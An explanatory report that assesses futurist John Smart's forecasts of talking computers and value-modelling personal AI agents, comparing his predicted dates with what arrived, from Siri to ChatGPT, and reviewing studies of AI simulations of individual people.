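# John Smart's forecasts of conversational interfaces, personal AIs and digital twins

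## Who John Smart is and what he forecast

John M. Smart is an American futurist and the founder of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, a small nonprofit that studies why technological change speeds up and how people might steer it. Since 2003 he has forecast that people would talk to their computers in ordinary language, and that each person would then have a software agent (a program that takes actions as well as answering questions) with a model of that person's values. The agent would advise its user and run errands for them. Smart has called it a digital twin, a cybertwin, a personal sim and, most recently, a personal AI. He began writing about it eight years before Apple put the voice assistant Siri on the iPhone and nineteen years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which got most people used to conversing with a computer.

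According to AbeBooks' author biography *John Smart*, Smart began his career by co-founding and running Hyperlearning, a science tutoring and test preparation company. He later took a master's degree in futures studies at the University of Houston and studied physiology and medicine at the University of California, San Diego. Nearly everything he has written since draws on biology. In 1999, according to Edge's *John Smart*, he started SingularityWatch.com, a website about the technological singularity, the conjectured point at which machines improve faster than people can follow.

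The foundation dates from 2003 and has run a conference, a newsletter, monthly discussion meetings in several American cities and an undergraduate course. According to Danaylov's *John Smart* (2022), Smart also co-founded the Evo-Devo Universe research community in 2008, has lectured at the Naval Postgraduate School since 2012, and heads Foresight University, a training company founded in 2016. He has written a textbook, *Introduction to Foresight*; "foresight" is the profession's word for disciplined thinking about the future.

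Smart's project closest to the subject of this report was the Metaverse Roadmap, an attempt to forecast the next twenty years of the three-dimensional web. It began with a summit at Stanford Research Institute in May 2006. The overview that Smart published with Jamais Cascio and Jerry Paffendorf in 2007 covered virtual worlds, digital copies of real places, augmented reality and lifelogging (keeping a continuous automatic record of what one says and does). An interviewer at the summit asked Smart which development would matter most to society more than ten years out. In the transcript, Elon University's *One of 24 Metaverse Summit question-answer sets*, Smart says the metaverse is important but names the conversational interface, which lets people speak or write to a computer in ordinary language and get an answer in the same form.

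### A forecast in three steps

Smart has spread his forecast across interviews, short essays, an unfinished online book and a piece of fiction, and has never set it out as a formal model. Pieced together, the forecast is that computers will learn to converse, which will let each person train an agent in their own values. Once millions of people have such agents, Smart expects power to shift towards ordinary people and away from the institutions that now make choices for them.

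Smart's forecasts start with conversation because he thought the keyboard kept people and machines apart. He said in 2006 that we don't think of computers as part of us because we type at them. Speech would let people use a skill they already had. He expected that at some point in the 2010s computers would speak only a sort of pidgin, but would be useful even though nobody would think them intelligent.

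The second step follows because talking to a machine also teaches it. The user praises or corrects an answer and the agent adjusts, which Smart found far more natural than installing the latest software. Afflictor's *Twins Will Start Out Primitive* reproduces the opening of Smart's essay "The Cybertwin: Your Emerging Digital Self", in which the agent would also learn from the user's writings, old email and lifelogs, along with spoken feedback, to build a crude model of the user's preferences and values. Smart imagines a shopper who chooses one brand over another because the agent has judged it a better match for what the shopper cares about.

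The last step in Smart's forecast is political. He predicted early on, and with some confidence, that agents that protect their users' interests would lead to "a much more democratic society".

Smart explains why the third step has to wait for the first in *Human Performance Enhancement in 2032* (2004), a scenario he wrote for the US Army Logistics Transformation Agency. The narrator, a fictional 22-year-old Army analyst writing in January 2032, says that Wikipedia, open-source software and consumer rating sites were early attempts to pool what people know and want, but that they could not really take off until a talking interface could guide people through the choices. Smart calls the resulting record of everybody's choices and goals the "valuecosm".

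If computers had never learned to converse, the rest of Smart's forecast would have failed too. But computers can converse very well without anyone owning an agent that models its owner's values, and everyone could own such an agent without gaining any power over the company that runs it. Each step therefore needs its own evidence, and success at the first is only weak evidence for the third.

The Army scenario is the fullest early statement of the chain, but it needs some care as evidence because Smart has revised it. His copyright line runs from 2004 to 2016, and in his header he describes the changes since 2004 as very minor and lists only changes of name. He made other changes too, such as adding a mention of the Evo-Devo Universe community starting in 2008, which he cannot have written in 2004. A blogger's review from March 2005, Future Imperative's *Two Different Government Views of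 the Future*, quotes long passages that match today's version almost word for word. The differences are small. For example, Smart has since narrowed "brain-machine interfaces" to implantable ones. So most of the text in those passages is as old as he says, but a striking detail elsewhere in the scenario might have been added later.

### Evolutionary development

Most technology forecasters are wary of dates, and most would rather bet on a trend than on a particular product. Smart has a theory of why they are right to prefer trends but too cautious about dates. He calls it evolutionary development, or evo-devo, and takes both words from biology. He uses "evolution" for random, creative change that nobody can predict, and "development" for change that follows a set course, as when an embryo becomes an adult. *The Evo Devo Universe Community*, an introduction to the research group's work, applies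 both ideas to all complex systems and describes each system as being in continual tension between the two.

His plainest example, from the Army scenario, is the toilet. John Harington invented a water closet in 1596. It was cheap, but hardly anyone wanted one for two hundred years because customs about cleanliness had not yet changed. Once water closets spread, cities had a reason to build sewers, and the flush toilet then became standard. Smart has some of the history wrong (Harington's device did flush, and London built its main sewers in the 1860s, not the 1890s), but the example still illustrates his point. A crowded, growing city was going to end up with piped sanitation of some kind, but in 1596 it was an open question who would invent the fixture, what it would look like and how long people would reject it.

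Applied to technology, the theory separates forecasts of lasting trends from forecasts of particular products and businesses. The Acceleration Studies Foundation's *How ASF Benefits You* makes this distinction explicitly. It lists computation, technological efficiency and economic productivity as examples of accelerations that continually advance, and groups "the rise and fall of specific technologies and business models" with market valuations and political cycles, which come and go. Smart can therefore be confident that a conversational interface is coming, and roughly when, without knowing whose it will be. In the scenario, people first hold useful conversations with a product called the Google Avatar OS, in 2015. By his own theory the product is incidental, and his forecast should be judged on whether ordinary people would be talking to their computers and getting things done.

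Smart considers progress in computing predictable because of what he calls STEM compression, where the letters stand for space, time, energy and matter. Each generation of computers does the same work with less of all four. He argues that a system that manages this will outcompete one that does not, so the leading edge of technology keeps moving towards smaller, faster and more efficient computing, whatever happens to any one firm. Biological enhancement lacks this advantage. Bodies are old, delicate and hard to re-engineer, so the Army of 2032 gives its people better software instead of altering their genes.

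The 2005 reviewer in Future Imperative was not persuaded, granting that Smart had developed the possibilities of information technology well but complaining that he had dismissed everything else, even something as modest as powered armour for soldiers. The reviewer also cited another government document, the 2002 report *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, which recommended making nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive technology together a national research priority. Two exercises for the same government, two years apart, had therefore sorted the same technologies differently. Smart has been closer to right than the reviewer about information technology, but the disagreement suggests that deciding what counts as "developmental" takes a good deal of judgement that the theory does not supply.

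A forecaster who divides outcomes into predictable and evolutionary ones can excuse any miss by saying afterward that the product was evolutionary, and so unpredictable, all along. Smart's forecast avoids this problem because he said beforehand which part was supposed to be predictable and gave approximate years for it. The theory itself is harder to defend, and he has been fairly open about that. In *Category Models*, part of his free online book, the Foresight Guide, Smart recommends the evolution-and-development model as one of the most useful to practitioners but concedes that he offers "little evidence at present" for its special status. His Acceleration Studies Foundation makes a stronger claim in *Articles and Books*, citing considerable evidence, including convergent evolution (unrelated species arriving at the same solution, as octopuses and mammals did with the camera-like eye),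 though it allows that full scientific acceptance may take several more generations. In the Army scenario, a fictional physicist named Clive Ramanja shows in 2023 that accelerating computation is built into the laws of the universe, but nobody has proved this in reality.

Smart still reasons this way. In a January 2025 essay, Smart (2025) argues that the only way to build advanced and trustworthy AI agents is to retrace how biology developed intelligence, emotion and immunity. This is a stronger claim than his forecast of talking computers because it specifies a single method as well as a result.

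### The names

Smart has used different names for largely the same idea. He dates his writing on the subject to 2003. *Your Digital Twin*, a note he offered to the organisers of a 2015 conference, lists two early articles: one from 2003 on what he then called the linguistic user interface, and the 2004 Army scenario. That later list is the basis for placing the 2003 article first in the series. "Digital twin" was the scenario's original term for the agent, and Smart used it again at the 2006 summit.

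In December 2008 Smart changed the term to "cybertwin" because he thought it was simpler. He changed it back in December 2014 because other people had begun to use "digital twin" and "personal software agent" more often. He had already been talking to newspapers about digital twins since that September. A year later he renamed the agents "personal sims", or just "sims". Futurism's *Tech Giants Are Racing to Be the First*, an article about the race to build a single do-everything assistant, credits a series by Smart on personal AI assistants, "aka Sims", as its inspiration.

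Smart now calls this software "personal AI", or PAI. His Foresight Guide, first published in 2016, devotes most of a chapter to it. The chapter, "Your Digital Self", is still marked as in process and has headings for agents in politics, health, finance and five other parts of life. The word "twin" emphasizes how closely the software resembles its user, and the new name shifts the emphasis to whose software it is. Elsewhere in the Guide, Smart describes the personal AI as a private advisor, and privacy and the user's control have since become part of what he means by the term.

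Another drawback of the term "digital twin" is that engineers use it to mean a simulation of a particular physical object. In an example from People Like You's *Digital Twins Like You*, a jet engine carries hundreds of sensors, whose readings let a computer model track the engine and predict how it will behave. A newsletter essay, *We're Having Digital Twins*, traces the term to Michael Grieves, who developed the technique with John Vickers of NASA to manage a product over its life. An engineer's twin must be accurate and has no user to side with, whereas Smart's can be crude as long as it acts for the person it models.

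The same essay describes a use that falls between the two and is easier to confuse with Smart's. Marketers build a "digital twin of the customer," a simulated person that a company can use to study buying habits. Like Smart's twin, it models a person's preferences and may well draw on some of the same data, but it serves the seller's interests.

### What was not new

The ideas of a talking computer and a helpful agent predate Smart's forecasts. Apple showed both in a 1987 short film, *Knowledge Navigator*, which Lifeboat Foundation's *AI in 2030* (2025) credits to the computer scientist Alan Kay. In the film, a professor chats with a bow-tied figure on the screen of a folding tablet, who goes through the day's appointments, takes calls and finds research papers on request. The film was staged, with no working software, but anyone who had seen it would have found the Army analyst's digital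 twin familiar.

Working software came soon after. In 1994 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab published "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload", which described programs that sorted email, scheduled meetings, filtered news and recommended entertainment. An agent learned by observing its user's actions, taking corrections, studying examples the user gave it and querying other users' agents. It also estimated its confidence in each prediction, and the user set two confidence thresholds. Above the lower one the agent made a suggestion, and above the higher one it acted. Maes's agents already included much of Smart's second step, including the training by feedback, and his cybertwin essay lists relief from information overload as one of the agent's purposes.

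Maes's agents each learned a person's habits in one narrow task. Smart wanted a single agent that would learn what its user cared about and apply that to decisions ranging from grocery shopping to voting. He also estimated when people would have one.

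## When computers would learn to converse

At the Metaverse Roadmap summit in May 2006, Smart forecast that computers would learn to converse some time between 2012 and 2019. In the Elon University transcript, he looks forward to computers that answer "in a natural conversational tone" and says "you can actually chart" their arrival. He pictured children in 2015 talking to the web through a cell phone and learning anything they wanted, as fast as their curiosity drove them. He thought they would grow up a fundamentally different generation, and that people would remember the years before as the Wild West. He also expected that some time after 2016 an avatar would whisper in his ear the word he was trying to find.

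Smart didn't show the chart. The closest thing to evidence in the interview is his remark that Google couldn't interpret the word "near" six months earlier, but that users could now type "coffee shops near San Pedro". He counted that as a five-word sentence and considered it much more natural than what people had typed before.

### Counting the words in a search

Smart's foundation had made the fuller argument eight months earlier, in the programme for a debate at Stanford. According to Acceleration Studies Foundation's *Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), the average query was 1.3 words long on the search engine AltaVista in 1998 and 2.7 on Google in 2005. If length kept doubling every seven years, it would reach 5.4 words in 2012 and 10.8 in 2019. The programme is unsigned, but Smart named the same two years in the interview, so the chart is very probably his.

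The projected query length in words is 2.7 × 2^((year − 2005)/7), which passes seven in the second half of 2014. This fits the foundation's hope that seven-word queries might be common by 2015. The foundation chose seven because it took the average spoken sentence to be fourteen words, and a computer that handled sentences half that long could converse "semi-naturally". The programme's examples include asking the bathroom what to take for a cough and asking the oven how to bake a pie.

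Smart, Cascio and Paffendorf repeated the argument in 2007 in *Metaverse Roadmap*. They described a conversational interface as a system that could handle typed or spoken "sentences" of seven words or more, and gave the average search length as three words.

Later figures are scarce and come mostly from marketers. Briefly's *Voice Search Ads Are Changing Google's Search Term Report*, a summary of an advertising article, has the best available figures, an average of 2.8 words in 2022 and 9 to 10 in 2026.

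| Year | Projected words per query | Reported words per query | Source of reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.3 | 1.3 | Acceleration Studies Foundation |
| 2005 | 2.7 | 2.7 | Acceleration Studies Foundation |
| 2007 | 3.3 | about 3 | Smart and colleagues |
| 2022 | 14.5 | 2.8 | Briefly |
| 2026 | 21.6 | 9 to 10 | Briefly |

If these numbers are roughly right, the trend stopped almost as soon as the foundation had described it. Other marketing data suggest that queries did get longer, but nowhere near fast enough to double in length every seven years. Murray (2012), an analyst at Experian, reported a growing share of British searches with four or more words, and Neil Patel's *Evolution Of Search Query Lengths* (2024) shows queries of one or two words falling from 41.8% to 18.1% of the total.

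The starting figure is also doubtful, and an error in it may account for most of the growth in the foundation's chart. Craig Silverstein and colleagues analyzed about a billion AltaVista requests in *Analysis of a Very Large AltaVista Query Log* (1998) and found an average of 2.35 terms per query. Growth from 2.35 to 2.7 in seven years means a doubling about every 35 years, and at that rate searches would reach seven words in the 2050s.

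Even with good data, it isn't obvious that longer queries show that a machine understands them. In the search engines of the time, extra words mostly hindered the search, and people who began by typing full questions soon learned to stop. Cutts, who worked at Google, explains in *How has query syntax changed since voice search has become more popular?* that a search engine normally joined the words of a query with "and", so each added word left fewer results. Google's research director, Peter Norvig, told Greene (2007), in *Q&A*, that typing "What is the capital of France?" got no better results than "capital of France". He said Google was concentrating on words and phrases rather than sentences.

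The foundation's idea is still partly right. People write at length to a machine only if it helps, so longer queries are a fair sign that machines have become better at understanding them. But queries lengthen only after that improvement. On Briefly's figures, they stayed short for seventeen years and then more than tripled in length in four, after conversational programs had arrived. Someone watching the average in early 2022 would have concluded that talking computers were still far off.

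### The Roadmap's later date

Smart was more cautious when he wrote with colleagues. The 2007 Roadmap gave its firmer expectations for the next ten years and its speculations for about the next twenty. In it, Smart and colleagues wrote that the conversational interface might become a key driver only in the later period, 2016 to 2025, and listed it among topics that their four scenarios barely mentioned or neglected. Elsewhere they dated the interface "post 2016?" and thought that really powerful lifelogs would not arrive before it. Wearable devices that whisper answers into the ear might not arrive before it either.

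Most contributors to the project expected a conversational interface some time after 2012, and a substantial portion expected it after 2017 or never. The Roadmap would have left readers much less sure than listeners at the summit, but it doesn't contradict the interview. A technology can exist for some years before it drives anything, and the two ranges overlap from 2016 to 2019.

Citing Steven Schnaars's book *Megamistakes* (1989), Smart and his co-authors also warned that even the best long-range technology forecasts succeed only about half the time. They left readers to find out later which half of their own predictions was correct. One failed prediction came from the project's survey of its summit experts. The thirty who replied expected, on average, that by 2016 half of internet users in developed countries would be using a 3D avatar every week for something other than games and entertainment,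 which did not come close to happening.

The Roadmap put three-dimensional worlds first and conversation later, but conversation reached the mass public while the metaverse still lacked a mass audience. BCC Research's *Why the arrival of ChatGPT is a good thing for the metaverse* (2023) reports that Google searches for "metaverse" fell by around 80% in a year, which measures hype more than use but does show where attention went. Smart's instinct in 2006 that conversation was the "central lynchpin" was better than the emphasis of the Roadmap, which he edited.

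### Other people's dates

Forecasters had been predicting talking computers for years, usually within a decade. In January 1995, the newsletter editor Jesse Berst expected the first serious interfaces combining speech recognition with language processing to arrive in 2000. His forecast is in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet.

The natural comparison with Smart's forecasts is those of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking, and would carry out most routine business transactions, such as buying things or booking travel, with a "virtual personality". Automated telephone lines and dictation software existed by 2009, but only a minority of writing and shopping went through them. People typed their text and booked flights by filling in web forms.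 Kurzweil's forecast was easier to check than Smart's, because he said "most" and named a single year, and it failed more plainly.

The specialists in the foundation's 2005 debate expected similarly rapid progress. Rodriguez (2005), in *Progress in Search*, reported that Ron Kaplan, who directed natural language research at the Palo Alto Research Center, compared using a computer to talking to a one-year-old, because you can't say what you want or get what you need, and adding words usually produces no hits. He predicted that computers would reach the level of an eight-year-old by 2010. He thought the hardware needed two more cycles of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Marti Hearst of Berkeley, who advised Yahoo on search, expected online travel agencies to behave like a real travel agent in about four years, and expected a pretty good desktop assistant in about five.

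Both were working in the field, and their forecasts were far too early. By 2013 Kaplan, in *The Conversational User Interface*, conceded that talking interfaces had taken many more years to develop than graphical ones, though work on both had begun about forty years before. He believed the infrastructure was now in place. Smart's range of six to thirteen years looks restrained next to these forecasts.

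### From Siri to spoken conversation

Apple put Siri on the iPhone in October 2011, just before Smart's window opened. In *Intelligent UI*, Siri's co-creator Tom Gruber explains that users were meant to say what they wanted in their own words, and the machine would work out what they meant and which services to call. Amazon introduced its assistant Alexa in 2014 in the Echo, a loudspeaker it sold widely in the United States from the middle of 2015. Google Assistant followed in 2016. Google promised that the assistant would keep track of a conversation, so that someone who asked what was on at the cinema could add that the children were coming and get a list of family films.

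Most people asked for less than that. Google lists the weather, the news, music, calls to friends, nearby restaurants, alarms and reminders among the popular uses of its Assistant, and few of these take more than one exchange.

Whether Smart was right depends on which of his phrases is used to judge him. The "pidgin" he expected arrived on time, since Siri and Alexa fit that description almost exactly and were widely used in homes and on phones well before 2019.

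Smart's forecast, however, mentions the years 2012 to 2019 together with the "natural conversational tone". No product on sale in 2019 could hold a natural conversation on any subject its user raised. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three years after the forecast period ended, and at first people could only type to it. When OpenAI added speech the following year, it used one program to transcribe the user's words, a language model to write a reply and another program to read the reply aloud. This process lost the speaker's tone of voice and left long pauses. In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single model that could both take in and produce sound. The company gave its average response time as 320 milliseconds, similar to that of a person in conversation, compared with 5.4 seconds for GPT-4 under the earlier system. Paying users got the new voice mode that autumn.

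On the stricter reading, Smart's forecast was three years too early for typed conversation and about five years too early for speech, counting from the end of his range. This reading seems fairer, because a voice assistant that could only follow simple commands, such as setting a kitchen timer, would not deserve the importance he gave the conversational interface. The Roadmap's range of 2016 to 2025 covers both ChatGPT and the 2024 voice modes, though a range that wide was more likely to include them.

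The forecast is weakest on the children of 2015. A child that year could ask a phone for the capital of France and hear the answer, but asking why it was Paris would probably have brought up a list of web pages. Teaching by conversation came later. *Quit Playing Language Games with My Heart* (McGrath, 2024) describes how the language-learning apps Duolingo and Babbel added back-and-forth dialogues to their multiple-choice and drag-and-drop vocabulary games after large language models became available. By 2026 a child with a phone can talk through almost any school subject with an LLM assistant, interrupt it and ask it to explain again. This is very much what Smart described, but it came about a decade later than he expected.

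### What large language models changed

Siri and its contemporaries added a language interface to existing software. Explosion, which makes language-processing tools, compares such an interface to the buttons and menus of a graphical one, since a developer still had to connect it to an application, whose design still determined most of what the user could do. A typical assistant turned speech into text, matched the text to one of a list of known requests, picked out details such as a time or a place, called the right service and read out a prepared reply. If the request was not on the list, the assistant apologised or searched the web.

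A large language model has no such list. Its developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and much of how people talk to one another. The developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, so it can answer a bare "why?". In 2005, Kaplan illustrated the difficulty with the sentence "The fish seemed ready to eat", in which the fish may be hungry or cooked. A language model usually resolves such ambiguities from the surrounding words, without a hand-written rule.

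In its programme, Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation placed its hopes in the growing stock of human language on the web, much more powerful computers and "bottom up" statistical methods, all of which large language models depend on. But it gave equal weight to ontologies, hand-built sets of rules about how concepts relate, and left open whether symbolic or statistical methods would work better. It also expected hundreds of millions of users to "prune" the system towards human grammar, whereas language models learned grammar from text that people had already written.

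The speakers at the debate came no closer to the whole method. According to Rodriguez, Kaplan wanted a separate component for each job, including speech, grammar, inference and dialogue. Hearst came closer than Kaplan with the example of a spelling corrector that learned from millions of users' mistakes because no dictionary held enough words. Google's Alfred Spector and Franz Och made a similar prediction in their forecast of search in 2019. According to a summary by techpartner.news, they expected computers to learn meanings and intentions from the collective behaviour of billions of people.

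None of them proposed training one network to predict text and then talking to it. That approach became practical after 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that computers can train efficiently on very large amounts of text. Under Smart's theory of evolutionary development, nobody could have been expected to predict the transformer in 2006. But the theory doesn't justify the chart's assumption that search engines would improve steadily until they could converse.

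## An agent that learns its user's values and acts for them

Smart's agent would learn from conversation and from records its user had already left. He describes the design most concisely in the opening of the cybertwin essay, which Afflictor reproduces.

### What the agent learns from and what it does

The agent would start with the user's old email and other writings. Most users have years of email, which shows what they promised, refused and argued about. A lifelog would add things they didn't write down. In the 2006 interview transcribed by Elon University, Smart imagines software turning everything he says into text, from which even a simple avatar could learn a good deal about him. The user would also give the agent spoken feedback, the only one of these inputs meant for the agent.

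In his note for the 2015 conference, Smart called the agent's crude model of its user "statistical". This makes the model much easier to build, because it can estimate what a person will probably want from what they have said and done before, without understanding them. In the Army scenario, Smart argues that this would work because human behaviour is highly repetitive.

In the essay, Smart expects the agent to start with small jobs, such as filtering information and answering simple questions, and later to guide purchases, learning and even voting. In 2006 he also wanted it to handle his scheduling and screen strangers before he met them. By 2032, in the scenario, the Army analyst's twin coaches the analyst in what to say, finishes sentences when the analyst is tongue-tied, searches the internet around the clock and brings back offers of business and social contracts. The agent should stay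 out of only one kind of question, whether to die for family or country. Smart writes that a good avatar then stays silent and tells its user to decide.

These jobs carry very different risks, because a bad filter loses a message, a bad purchase costs money, and a vote can't be taken back. The essay's opening has no rule for when the agent should act and when it should ask, though Pattie Maes had proposed one in 1994, using two confidence thresholds. Smart offered his own rule much later, in an early 2026 essay in *The Ultimate Team-Up*, by Smart, Vivancos and colleagues. He tells readers never to let a single AI make a critical decision, but to ask two or more competing systems and pause if the answers differ.

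### The shopper and the two brands

In Smart's supermarket example, the agent compares products in the background, using public data and the shopper's history. It speaks up or shows a sign when it finds a product that better matches the shopper's "expressed values and preferences".

Smart gave no formula for the match. The simplest one would rate each product on everything the shopper cares about, multiply each rating by a weight for how much the shopper cares, and add up the results. For a shopper who is buying eggs and cares only about price and the treatment of the hens, the usual brand might rate 0.9 on price and 0.2 on welfare, and a rival brand 0.5 and 0.9. The agent could get the weights from receipts or from what the shopper has told it.

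| Source of the weights | Weight on price | Weight on welfare | Usual brand's score | Rival brand's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past purchases | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| What the shopper says | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

An agent that learned the shopper's values from receipts would not suggest switching brands, while one that learned them from what the shopper said would recommend the rival brand. Smart's phrase "expressed values" suggests the second. Either source can mislead the agent, since people sometimes say what sounds good and sometimes buy cheap eggs because money is short.

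Smart takes a clearer side in the Army scenario. The analyst says that people tell their twins what they want "in moments of conscious resolve" and spend the rest of the time behaving like undisciplined kids, while the twins patiently steer them back. So the agent is meant to coach its user more than copy them. This creates a further difficulty that Smart doesn't discuss. Once the agent has steered a few hundred purchases, the purchase history reflects the agent's recommendations as well as the shopper's tastes, so it becomes a poorer guide to what the shopper wants.

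### A private model

Whoever sets the weights in that sum decides which eggs the shopper buys, and egg producers would pay to set them. Smart's answer is that the model must belong to the user. In The Futurists' *John Smart, CEO of Foresight University* (2023), the transcript of a June 2022 podcast episode, he describes a model that people train by poking, swiping and talking to it, and that sits on an encrypted cloud like their texts and email. He thought people would then have, for the first time, an AI that could nudge them "better than the marketers can".

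Smart was already worried about this in 2006, when he wanted as much control as possible over the data his digital extensions held. By 2022 he was describing the present as the bottom of an "adaptive valley", where marketers are most able to target people and people are least able to respond.

The comparison with email is loose. Most email providers encrypt messages but keep the keys, so only the company's own rules keep advertisers out. With end-to-end encryption, only the user has the key, so the provider's computers can't read the model to run it. The agent then has to run on the user's own device, or on special servers built so that even their operator can't look inside. Apple announced a system of such servers, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. In his 2026 essay, Smart expects personal AIs to run in a "secure private cloud" from the major AI providers, which would need something similar.

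Researchers at the MIT Media Lab share some of Smart's worries. Their Mind Mapper, prepared for a conference in March 2026, models how one person reasons, and they suggest using it to build decision aids that account for that person's biases. They prioritised local ownership of the data and released the system as open source, but they warn that detailed models of behaviour could also help someone manipulate the person being modelled.

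### Smart's dates for the agent

Smart's earliest forecast of such an agent gives one of his latest dates. In his 2004 scenario, people talk to software in 2015 but have no semi-smart guide to their choices until the early 2020s. He has revised the scenario since, so this detail may not be original. In 2006, he expected his own avatar to be prompting him some time after 2016.

The cybertwin essay gives the date "circa 2015-2020". Afflictor's extract is undated, but Smart used the word "cybertwin" between December 2008 and December 2014, so he probably wrote the essay in those years. The name is not a perfect guide to the date, because 33rd Square's *John Smart Talks Digital Twins, AI and STEM Compression* (2013) introduces an interview from the middle of that period under the older name.

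In September 2014 Smart told Business Insider that digital twins could start making decisions for people within five years. Newspapers quickly reported the forecast. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, also gave five years, while *'Digital twins' will make decisions for us* (2014), a repost of MailOnline's report, gives five years in one place, six in another and 2020 in the headline. The twins would schedule appointments and hold conversations with other people for their users. Soon afterwards, in his note to Arizona State University's law school for the 2015 conference, Smart wrote that "many technologists" expected agents with crude models of people's values by the end of the decade.

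Most of these dates fall between 2015 and 2020, but the agent did not arrive in those years. The closest was probably Google Duplex, which from late 2018 could telephone a restaurant and book a table in a natural-sounding voice. It held a conversation on its user's behalf, as Smart had said software would, but it worked from the party size and booking time and had no model of its user's preferences.

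Some engineers thought personal digital twins were much further off. In an e-book on the subject from the engineers' professional body, IEEE (2022), one contributor estimated that a twin mimicking every aspect of a person would take a few decades, and doubted that anyone should want one. The word "twin" suggests a much more complete copy than Smart's agent needs to be, since the agent can be useful with a rough idea of its user's tastes.

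### The revision of January 2025

Two years after ChatGPT, millions of people were talking to computers, but Smart had become more pessimistic about personal AIs. Smart (2025) expected them to be "only weakly powerful and weakly adopted" for at least the next decade. He thought the economics didn't work while AI systems couldn't act for people and the public mistrusted them. His examples were Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which was struggling to win over schools and parents, and Pi, a chatbot designed to be kind, whose maker Inflection had lost its leaders to Microsoft.

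The same essay gives Smart's signs that the personal AI has arrived. A user could tell the agent to permanently ban advertisements for a drug, a car or gambling from their own screens. They could complain about a product while using it, and the complaint would go on the public web, or into a private database if they accepted a discount. The agent would also advise them on boycotts and political reforms.

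These tests are harder than they look. A language model can easily recognise a gambling advertisement, but the app or television platform, rather than the user, decides what appears on the screen. Since 2020 Google has let people use a settings page to ask for fewer gambling and alcohol advertisements on YouTube. That setting is much weaker than a permanent ban across every screen a person owns.

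About a year later Smart sounded much more hopeful. In *The Ultimate Team-Up* he writes that personal AIs will learn and act while their users sleep, as OpenClaw users' agents do "even today". OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that became popular in January 2026. Both essays can be right, since a few enthusiasts running an agent on a spare computer still count as weak adoption. But one reason he had given for expecting a slow decade, that AI systems could not act, was already becoming outdated.

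### The agents of 2026

Smart's personal AI has to keep long-term notes on its user, act for them, model their values and stay under their control. A program can do either of the first two without the other, and the products of 2026 meet some of these requirements much better than others.

AI agents have advanced furthest in acting for their users. Since 2025 OpenAI has offered subscribers an agent that operates a web browser. It can fill in forms, book travel and shop, which covers many of the errands in the cybertwin essay, and it asks for confirmation before steps with real consequences, such as a purchase. OpenClaw, another agent, runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through ordinary messaging apps and can use most of the programs on the machine.

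Memory has improved too. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to remember facts about its user between conversations. OpenClaw keeps its notes in plain text files, including one about the user, which its owner can open and correct. These files are a fairly literal version of Smart's private data model, but there is a large gap in their privacy because many owners connect OpenClaw to a language model run by a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and that company then receives whatever information the agent needs for a task.

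An agent built on a language model usually has no separate values model, meaning a component that stores what its user cares about and how much. It has notes and past conversations, which the language model uses each time to infer what the user would probably want. This can work very well for choosing a hotel. But the user has no table of weights to inspect, so it is hard to tell whether the agent picked the hotel because it is quiet or because the hotel's web page was persuasive.

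The popular products are furthest from Smart's idea in who controls them. Meta, for example, makes nearly all its money from advertising, and its AI assistant could pass Smart's first test only if Meta let it remove ads.

The forecast of weak adoption still looks reasonable for agents that users control themselves. In his 2026 essay, Smart tells people not to "just rent AI", but concedes that the open-source agents they can run themselves have "very little security today". For now, people mostly have to choose between an agent that a large company maintains and one they must secure on their own.

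### How well software can imitate one person

How well language models can infer a person's values from notes and conversations depends on how well they can model an individual. Kjell Carlsson of the software company Domino Data Lab is optimistic, saying in IBM's *Meet your AI twin* that people are "far more predictable than we realize". Two large studies have tested this.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer questions as that person would. The people and their simulations took the same tests, including questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the people took them again two weeks later. The simulations matched about 69% of the people's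 survey answers. The people matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so Park and colleagues reported the simulations' accuracy as 85%, the first figure divided by the second.

Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and political leaning reached 71% on the same scale. Two hours of someone's life story therefore added 14 percentage points, a real gain but smaller than you might assume from the headline figure. The simulations were also worse at predicting people's behavior in games played for money than their survey answers.

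Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built twins of Americans who had each answered about 500 questions, and compared the twins' answers with the people's in 19 new studies. The twins were about 75% accurate, but simulations based on demographics alone were just as accurate. The correlation between a twin's answers and its person's answers averaged about 0.2, so the twins captured roughly 4% of the variation between people. A model that gives everybody the typical answer can be accurate without capturing individual differences, because most people are close to typical on most questions. The personal data did raise the correlation, so it helped the twins capture some of those differences.

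The models did worst on politics, and better for people who were well educated, well off and moderate. That is a drawback for an agent meant to help its user vote. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better.

Even a perfect score for predicting people's answers would not show that software knows what they value. Software that perfectly predicted the egg buyer would predict the purchase of cheap eggs. It would learn about the undisciplined kid in Smart's scenario and nothing about the moments of resolve, unless someone told it which of the two to serve. People also use their values to settle questions they have never faced, such as whether to move a parent into a care home, and their past answers may include nothing similar.

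On the podcast, Smart mentions AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, shortly before he turns to phones that model their owners' values. AlphaGo includes a "value network", which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The comparison this name suggests is limited, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Nobody has written such rules for a person's life, and the phone's owner may not be sure what they would be.

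### Twins of the dead

Newspapers most liked the part of the 2014 interview about death. Smart said that children would not visit their parents' tombstones but were "going to fire up our digital twins and talk to them." The twins would copy a dead person's voice and mannerisms as well as their opinions.

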